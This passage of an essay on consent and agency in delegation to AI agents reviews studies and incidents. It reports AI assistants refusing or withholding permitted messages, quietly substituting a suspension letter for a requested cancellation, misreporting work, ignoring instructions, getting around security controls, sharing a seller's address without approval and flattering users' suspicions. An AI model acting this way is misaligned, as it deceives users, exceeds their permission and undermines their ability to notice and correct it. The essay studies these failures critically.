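Two of the other criteria need tightening. In his summary, Singh requires beliefs that are "true and complete", which the foresight problem makes impossible for a general-purpose system. In his discussion, he requires only that they include the relevant facts, which is easier to defend, though somebody must still decide what is relevant. The second criterion concerns power, which is a matter of degree. Almost every user is weaker than the company, and if that alone invalidated consent, nobody could validly consent to an ordinary purchase such as a train ticket. "Subjugate" suggests something worse than inequality, but Singh gives no threshold.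 He also leaves open whether consent from a desperate person makes an action right.

Singh also borrows a distinction between doing wrong and being culpable from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. Someone who causes harm by acting without the consent they needed does wrong, but they are culpable only if they didn't believe they had it. The distinction matters for AI agents because they often act on a record of consent that the user can no longer see or correct.

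### An agent told to "book my trip"

Suppose Nora and her friend Ada decide to spend four days in Lisbon. Nora connects an AI agent to her email, calendar and bank card, gives it the dates and a budget, and types "book my trip".

Nora has clearly permitted the agent to search, and presumably to pay for flights and a room within the budget. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, discuss the authority of account holders to let an automated proxy use privileges they already have. On their definition, the agent may not do anything in the account that Nora could not do herself. This limit is very wide. It would not stop the agent from spending her savings on a suite, because Nora is free to do that, even though she did not mean to let the agent do it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and surveyed 115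 more, and concluded that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended.

Nora's request to "book my trip" doesn't make clear which steps she has consented to. The agent reads her calendar to check the dates, and the calendar contains a medical appointment. It searches her old emails to choose a hotel and finds one she booked with Paul. It then buys a non-refundable fare because it is 40 euros cheaper. Permission to pursue a goal normally includes permission for the ordinary means of reaching it, but it is unclear whether that covers a step that is irreversible, exposes something private or involves someone new.

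Failed steps can also have lasting effects. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent sends the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. Nora's agent might likewise tell a hotel that Ada needs a step-free room, and then learn that the hotel is full. Nora agreed to the disclosure only to get a room, but the hotel now has the information even though she didn't get one.

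The agent may also pass work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that each may have its own identity and credentials, and that even choosing an online service over local processing sends the user's inputs to another party. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) describes a person who lets an agent send meeting invitations and pass that permission on to other agents, one of which invites somebody the person doesn't want there. Apeiron asks whether the person has given up the right to decide who comes. It would be odd to think so, because the person agreed only to share the work of inviting people. A sensible default is to give each agent only the permission its own part requires. A hotel-booking agent, for example, needs Nora's dates and budget, but not her emails.

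Apeiron models consent as an agreement between two agents about an action and a goal, with conditions attached. The agreement ends when it expires, the parties withdraw, the goal is reached, or someone breaks a condition. Under this model, Nora's permission ends once the trip is booked, so an agent that later finds a cheaper room has to ask her before switching.

A user's permission may not be enough for an AI agent to use an online service on her behalf. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. But they report that a standard is forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity under which an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the platform.

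A case similar to the Lisbon one happened in September 2026. Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer on Facebook Marketplace the seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). The seller, Matt Robb, had entered his address as the pickup location for a keyboard but said he never allowed Muse to share it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb traced the arrangement to a standing setting for messages and said he had expected Muse to ask for his approval again before anyone visited.

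Just after the incident, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. Muse may have stayed within the setting and still gone well beyond what Robb thought he was agreeing to. If people consent to an action only as it is described to them, agreeing to "reply to buyers" doesn't obviously include agreeing to "invite them to my home".

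### Withdrawing permission

Suppose Ada breaks her ankle and Nora tells the agent to stop. The agent has already given tasks to a flight agent and a hotel agent, which both use the same payment agent. A confirmation message may be waiting to go out. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a withdrawal may not reach every agent in such a chain, so some will continue as if they still had consent. In Alexander's terms, an agent's operator could then wrong Nora without being culpable.

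Even if every message arrives, it is not obvious which agents should stop. Suppose Nora cancels only the hotel. One simple rule cuts off every agent below the hotel agent, including the payment agent, which still has to pay for the flights. Another rule cuts off only agents run by the same organisation and misses the rest. *VERA* (2026) proposes a more exact rule. Let G be the network of delegations, R(G) the set of agents that Nora's authority reaches through it, and e the delegation she withdraws. The agents in R(G) but not in R(G without e) should lose their authority. The payment agent keeps its authority because it is still connected to Nora through the flight agent, though it should now use that authority only for flights. *VERA* defines which agents should be cut off but leaves delivering the message to other systems.

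Nora may remain legally bound after her consent has ended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the common-law rules of agency to AI agents. Revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a principal who has presented an agent as authorised is still bound to third parties who deal with it in good faith and don't know of the change. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, the rule protected a trader who didn't know that the principal's insanity had ended the agent's authority. The rule is fair to the hotel, which couldn't have known that Nora had changed her mind. But an AI agent can deal with many businesses faster than ordinary notice can reach them. The proposed remedy is to send the revocation directly to each business's system, which would then refuse the transaction.

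Zhang and Xu want revocation to end the agent's credentials, stop pending actions and trigger data deletion. That would protect Nora from further steps, but it wouldn't refund the fare or erase what the first hotel was told about Ada. When a user can't withdraw later, their initial consent has to be more specific, and the agent should say which steps are final before it takes them.

### Bystanders

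Ada never opened an account with the agent's developer. By asking Nora to book for both of them, she allowed Nora to give an airline Ada's name and date of birth, but she may not have expected a software company to keep a record of her mobility.

An agent's action requires someone's consent only if it would otherwise wrong them. Singh goes too far in suggesting that, ideally, anyone the action might affect adversely should consent to it. The traveller who would have taken the last room in the hotel is worse off because Nora booked it, but she didn't need his permission. Revealing a health problem to strangers, however, may well wrong someone.

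Nora can ask Ada, but she cannot ask everyone whose messages the agent may read in her inbox. Gabriel and colleagues observe that relying on consent means following one party's wishes at a time, so they use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting it came from, whoever the user is. They imagine an assistant that, while negotiating over a restaurant, reveals that the user's partner has an appointment at a sexual health clinic nearby. The user might not mind, but the partner would have good reason to. Limits on what an agent may keep and pass on have to protect people like the partner, because the user's consent cannot.

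The people an agent deals with directly have interests too. In the Muse case, the buyer believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, the seller. He agreed to meet Robb, who didn't know he was coming. Muse told the buyer that Robb was at home, and the buyer waited outside the building for about 20 minutes with his wife and daughter.

An agent acting for one person can also narrow another person's choices. In another example from Gabriel and colleagues, Rita and Robert each ask an assistant to find a restaurant for their dinner. Rita likes Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. If Rita's assistant books first and insists on its choice, Robert may feel coerced, and neither of them may realise that the assistants caused it. Robert asked for help finding a restaurant, which hardly means he agreed to let the assistants compete to book first. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that agents acting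 for several people need ways to negotiate and obtain consent from the group.

### Permission for each task, and the problem of prompts

The most direct response to unclear scope is to make permission fit the task. Zhang and Xu call for authorisation that is explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes an alternative to OAuth, a standard that lets one online service give another limited access to an account. OAuth permissions cover kinds of operation, such as making payments, but not details such as whom to pay and how much. Under the alternative, the user's request is itself the authorisation. A bank's server would allow only the steps needed to carry out the request faithfully, ask the user about any others, and leave no permission in place afterwards. This suits a request to pay a named hotel 240 euros. But "Book my trip" is so vague that the system would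 have to interpret it, and the interpretation would then determine what Nora counts as having authorised.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Twelve of the proposals are designed to spare users the work of writing rules, and five of those predict the rules from context, such as the user's request. A prediction of what Nora would allow is not her permission, even if it is accurate. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by another model, with little transparency or control. They let users change their permissions later, which few of the proposals allowed.

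The standard objection to permission prompts is that people stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80, the users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

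More careful reading would help only up to a point. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Nora might reasonably let the agent open a scan of her passport, and later let it send a file to a travel site, without realising that the file is the scan. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't learn the user's preferences from them.

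If fatigue were the only problem, people should do better when they set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on a model to review them, and the third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

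The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group.

Yan's result weakens the case against prompts, but a single session cannot show how people respond after months of seeing them. Approving every action did not work especially well either. The figures imply that about 40 per cent of the overreach still went through when people judged each action, compared with about 60 per cent under standing rules. Some of these approvals may have been valid consent to something new, since a person can decide that an extra step is a good idea, but it is hard to tell from a simulation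 in which people had nothing of their own at stake.

The better proposals ask users for permission less often and give them more to decide. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes bounded permissions, such as permission to email only addresses at one company, and its participants granted such permissions 3.5 times as often as with the usual prompts. Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring users to authenticate themselves for sensitive decisions and otherwise asking only when the agent departs from its expected path, though they say the right threshold is an open question. For "book my trip", it would make sense for the agent to ask before buying the non-refundable fare and before telling a hotel about Ada, but not before comparing prices.

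### Freedom to refuse

A person can understand exactly what they are agreeing to and still have little choice about it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, as well as the necessary mental abilities and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined two people who make choices all day but lack an adequate range of options. One is a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. The other is a woman hunted by a fierce animal on a desert island, whose every decision is about staying alive.

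For Raz, then, the variety of the options matters more than their number. If six companies offer assistants and all six keep users' conversations, Nora can choose which assistant writes her drafts, but she can't use any of them without giving up her privacy. She is still free to refuse their terms, because she can write to Paul by hand in an evening at most. A translator whose clients pay only for AI-assisted work may have no acceptable alternative to the same terms, because refusing them would mean giving up her income.

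Raz's requirement concerns the options people have, while the distinction between threats and offers concerns what somebody does to those options. An offer, unlike a threat, leaves a person who refuses it no worse off than some baseline. It can still be unwelcome. If a firm advertises a well-paid job that involves working with AI all day, a candidate may dislike the idea but need the money, yet the firm has only added to her options. If her current employer tells her to use AI or leave, whether that is a threat depends on the baseline, which could be keeping her job or keeping it on whatever terms the employer may properly set.

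Several employers have moved towards such an ultimatum. In an April 2025 memo, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, called reflexive use of AI a baseline expectation and said that performance reviews would include questions about it. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said on a podcast that year that he had told engineers to start using AI coding tools within a week and had dismissed some who had no good reason for not doing so. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture had begun tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider this in promotion decisions.

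Employers normally decide which tools their staff use, and few people think a company coerces its accountants by requiring a particular spreadsheet program. Requiring an employee to use an AI system is likewise usually legitimate, even if she doesn't want to use it. But an employer has a weaker claim to keep a lasting record of how she thinks and works than to choose her tools, and no obvious claim to influence her views on matters outside the job. If an agent sends messages under her name, she also needs to be able to check them, because colleagues will hold her responsible for their content.

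If an employee can't refuse an AI system's terms at the login screen without risking her job, her click on "I agree" adds little. Whatever permission the employer has comes from the employment relationship. If her promotion depends on how often she logs in, her logins don't show that she wants to use the system either.

People can also lose good alternatives without anyone threatening them. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that people with AI assistants may find it easier to arrange meetings with one another and come to favour other users, leaving out people without them. A person might then adopt an assistant mainly to avoid exclusion. This pressure can make the choice less voluntary, as compulsion can, but it comes entirely from what other people do.

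Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured how strong this pressure can be on social media. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, using real payments to encourage honest answers. If other students stayed, users wanted an average of 59 dollars to leave TikTok and 47 dollars to leave Instagram. Although the usual reasoning would value the products at no less than those amounts, users were willing to pay an average of 28 dollars to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and 10 dollars for the same on Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

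These are averages for students on two social networks. AI assistants may differ, since many people use them alone and would lose little if their friends stopped using them. The comparison fits best where one person's use puts others at a disadvantage, as it might among job applicants or among colleagues whom a manager ranks by output.

This does not make the students' consent invalid. Nobody threatened them, and most could have left with some inconvenience and loneliness. Each student gave the company permission to deal with them by joining, but the company could not infer from millions of such permissions that its users were glad the product existed. A student who wanted everyone to leave had no way to choose that, and deleting only her own account would have left her worse off.

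## Does a person who hands decisions to an AI system keep their agency?

People often hand decisions to others and stay in charge of their lives. Someone may let an accountant choose which deductions to claim, or let a waiter pick the wine. Delegation means handing over a decision or an action while keeping the authority to set limits on it and take it back. People who also give up that authority surrender their judgement, and they can do so without noticing.

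How much someone hands over to an AI system is a poor guide to whether they keep their agency. Nora could let an agent book every part of the Lisbon trip and remain in charge of it. She could also write every word to Paul herself and still give up her agency, if she first asked the assistant whether she was right to leave him and treated its answer as final.

### What the person who decides must be able to do

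A person who delegates decisions to an AI system keeps their agency if they can set the aim, notice when something has gone wrong, change the instructions and stop the system. They don't have to use these abilities constantly. Nora doesn't need to check every flight the agent considers, but she must be able to recognise a booking for the wrong week, and the agent must act on the new dates when she changes them.

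Noticing errors matters most in practice, because someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to change course or stop. Users need both information and competence to notice them. A full log of the agent's steps doesn't help a user who can't follow it, and even an expert can't find a mistake that the log leaves out. A person may also be free to stop using an assistant but unable to do the task without it. Nora can close the assistant's window whenever she likes, but if she can no longer write a difficult message without it, closing the window means not writing to Paul at all.

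A person can feel in control without having these abilities, or have them and feel powerless. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers on people who make things with AI systems, defines agency as starting an action intentionally and experiencing oneself as directing the outcome. It defines control as the concrete means of carrying out the intention. This definition of agency is risky because it includes a feeling. If Nora approves or rejects each of a dozen drafts with a click, she will probably feel that she is directing the outcome, even if she can't tell which draft expresses what she means. So asking users how much control they feel doesn't measure how much they have.

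### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for surrendered judgement in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had on Claude.ai, the consumer assistant made by the company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. On their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

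- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentic to their values;
- their actions are out of line with their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might press them to rank economic needs above the environment when those aren't their priorities. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position. The definition concerns how people handle their circumstances, whether good or bad, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values within it is not disempowered in this sense.

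The second condition is a failure of authenticity. Neither agency nor authenticity covers the first, because a person can act effectively on values that are entirely their own and still be badly wrong about the facts.

A transcript seldom shows what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, though a good doctor doesn't. They rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, for example, a conversation is mild if the user occasionally asks what the assistant thinks, moderate if the user regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user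 systematically hands it their moral judgement.

Anthropic's own models did the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Opus also summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations.

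Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with such potential. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements.

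Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so. But rating errors could make the figures too high. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

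The differences between subjects are more reliable because they are large. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use, the figure was below 1 per cent. Sharma and colleagues say this is because personal decisions depend on values and technical ones mostly don't. But part of the gap comes from the measure, because the scale for actions counts help with technical tasks as no distortion. It would not count a programmer who has lost track of what her own program does.

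The summaries describe conversations in which users surrendered their judgement to Claude. In one group, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full, including emojis, and advised them to wait three or four hours before replying. Users asked what to say, seemed to send the text almost unchanged, and came back for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. In another group, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and seldom asked what the user wanted from the relationship. Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already suspected. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation.

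In nearly all of these cases, users had asked for what they got. Some regretted it afterwards, such as those who sent messages Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, as one would expect if they still held it.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. These were treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. The stronger each factor was, the more often conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Authority and attachment had the strongest links to signs of actual disempowerment. The same model rated both the factors and the potential from the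 same text, so part of the link may come from how it rates intense conversations. It also made mistakes, such as flagging users for submitting to the assistant when they had told the assistant to call them "Master".

### What users approved of

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average, and this held across subjects.

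These ratings don't show that people like being disempowered. A conversation with the potential to disempower a user doesn't necessarily harm them, and some of these users may have received good advice and been right to approve of it. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply.

Among the cases with signs of actual distortion, approval was well below average where users had acted against their values. This was almost inevitable, because such cases were identified mainly by users' regret. Approval was above average where users had come to believe something false. Ratings can therefore help a company detect harm that users have recognised, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

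To see whether approval of this kind misleads training, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts how people will rate an answer. Anthropic had trained it for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. With more answers to choose from, disempowering replies should have become more common if the preference model scored them higher than other replies, and rarer if it scored them lower. Their frequency changed little, so the preference model did not reproduce the bias in the thumbs data, but it did not correct for it either. The model that judged the replies was also noisy, and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

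Moderate and severe potential became more common in the feedback data over the year, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise also happened within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. But users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

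All these results come from one company's product, and two of the four researchers worked for that company. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. The researchers also studied each transcript on its own, so they couldn't distinguish someone who asked for a script once from someone who had asked for one every day for a year.

### Are deference and loss of skill harmless in themselves?

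Sharma and colleagues hold that deferring to an AI system disempowers a person only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions against the person's values. They do not consider deference disempowering in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority.

This definition is too generous because it looks only at results. Suppose two patients follow the same doctor's good advice. One would seek a second opinion if the treatment stopped working, while the other would follow any instruction. Their results are the same, so neither is disempowered under this definition. But the second patient depends entirely on the doctor continuing to be good, and has lost the ability to notice error and change course. If agency is a capacity, as Prunkl says, that patient has less of it whether or not anything goes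 wrong. The researchers openly accept this, writing that situational disempowerment concerns "outcomes, not capacities". Their definition is reasonable for studying harm, but it can't settle whether a person still makes their own decisions.

What people defer about also matters. Nora has good reason to accept the assistant's account of how a notice period works, since she can check it and the assistant may well know more than she does. The assistant can also help her think about whether she wants Paul in her life, but its wide knowledge gives it no special authority on what she values.

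Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that losing a skill is disempowering only when the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on their values. For example, most people who use satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars, or never could, and are no worse off. This seems right, but the example is an easy one because drivers can see whether they have arrived. Someone who can no longer write a letter may also be unable to tell whether a letter is any good, since people often learn to judge work by doing it. So it matters which skills people lose when they use AI systems, and whether they need those skills to check what the systems do.

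### Performance after the help is gone

Researchers have tested this by letting people work with an AI system and then taking it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

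The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group who could get answers from it. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in scores shrank, with the AI group scoring 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again scored lower (76 per cent against 89) and skipped more questions (8 per cent against 1).

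How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, although the groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand.

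These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterward. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. The results are weak evidence that AI use makes people less persistent in life, but better evidence that getting answers from an assistant replaces practice.

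Longer tasks have produced similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a tutoring version designed to guide students partly prevented this loss.

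Programming is the closest case to oversight, because programmers who use AI have to judge code they didn't write. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster at the task. The lowest scores were among those who had delegated the work to the AI. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the developers who used AI learned less of what they would need to know to catch its mistakes in that code.

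People may not realise how much of their performance comes from the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles did better with AI than they later did alone. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. They chose whether to ask, so the gap may simply reflect weaker participants asking more often. But anyone who judged their ability by their results with AI would still have overrated it.

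Evidence from skilled work is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths called adenomas. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. The Hospitalist reported that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the decline was not due to beginners failing to learn.

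The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5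 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be a temporary habit of looking less carefully that ends when doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study can't rule out a modest lasting effect, since three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Even a temporary lapse would matter for oversight, because it would occur while doctors were using the AI and had to catch what it missed.

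### Noticing what an agent has done

An AI agent makes errors harder to notice because its user often sees a report of the work instead of the work itself. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task differently from how its user expected. For example, an agent might report that it updated 15 files when it updated only 14. The term doesn't cover cases where an agent tries to fix a program and can't.

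They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, published between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 descriptions of such failures and sorted them into 23 kinds. The most common were running on without making progress (15.4 per cent), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0 per cent), departing from the agreed plan (11.5 per cent) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3 per cent). Each of these affects an ability that delegation depends on. For example, users can't change course if the agent ignores their instructions, or see that they need to if it misreports its work.

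Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users of agents to read short scenarios and rate how serious and how noticeable each failure was. Participants tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed). The kinds rated both serious and hard to notice included getting around security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, and giving other agents too much power. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind, and their ratings of how noticeable a failure would be don't measure how often people miss it. Some may also have rated a failure as serious because it would be hard to spot.

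The same problem affects what people say about their own experience. Fifteen of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence had encountered this, but only five of 17 had encountered an agent getting around security controls. Security failures may be rarer, but users can report only the failures they have noticed. Before seeing the scenarios, only about half the participants could describe a specific delegation failure.

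People who had been through a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice, and were more willing to delegate again. Some had changed how they worked. After an agent went beyond its task, one participant discarded the changes, redid the work, and began routinely checking the record of changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. This is how delegation should work, but it takes time and expertise. A Reddit user quoted in the study complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who have precise records of every change and know how to read them. Someone who asks an agent to handle an insurance claim usually has neither the records nor the skill to read them.

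### Changing course

A user who has noticed a problem or changed her mind needs the system to follow her new instruction. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, examined cases where an assistant lets its picture of the user from earlier conversation override what she now asks for. Such an assistant gives too much weight to what the user said in the past, whereas a sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what she has just said.

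Yang first tested six models in ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In two versions the conversation supported the decision to remove Alex, and in a third it turned against it. The executive then asked for a message that reversed the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in four and mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation and wrote every message, so they did not generally refuse such requests.

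Of the 197 messages the models produced, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology. In a further test, a founder talked through a plan to take a company public, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board that the company would stay private. Only nine of 90 responses contained that email. Another 36 contained an email that announced a pause or a delay instead, and 45 withheld the email.

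To test whether people would catch such a change, Yang ran an experiment with 360 participants and an assistant whose replies were scripted. Participants played an investor who wrote a letter supporting a start-up, later decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. One group of 60 received it, while another group of 60 received a letter that suspended the investment and left it pending, with nothing to mark the difference.

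In the group that received the right letter, 53 people sent it. In the group that received the substituted letter, 52 people sent a letter, but 45 sent the suspension and only seven a cancellation. Participants could read the whole letter, ask for changes or hold it back, and anyone who objected to the substance got a corrected version. Those given the substituted letter also noticed little pressure. They rated how far the assistant had questioned their decision at an average of 2.57 on a seven-point scale, against 2.52 in the group whose assistant had simply complied. Their confidence in the decision did not differ detectably either.

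Not all 45 were deceived. Afterwards, 34 of them said that they wanted to suspend the investment, but so did 26 of the 60 people who had received the right letter, so many people changed their minds even when the letter was right. The other 11 are the clearest evidence of deception, because they sent the suspension and still said that they wanted to cancel. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so the experiment can't show who had read it carefully. It also used a made-up investment in which nobody could lose money. Even so, the assistant changed what most of the group did, and they experienced it much like ordinary help, which shows how far the control people feel can differ from the control they have.

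In other groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision before writing anything. Between 47 and 60 per cent of people in these groups sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when the assistant complied, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Open resistance can wear people down or delay them, and an assistant that withholds a harmless letter is not respecting its user's authority. The user at least knows the assistant has refused, though, and can insist or write the letter herself.

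An assistant may also refuse a request because its user wanted it to. In one of the public reports that Yang collected, a programmer told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, it declined, and he was delighted. The assistant was carrying out his decision, since he had set the limit himself. If he had insisted that he no longer wanted the rule, the assistant would have had to drop it for him to keep the authority to take back his delegation.

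### When help extends agency

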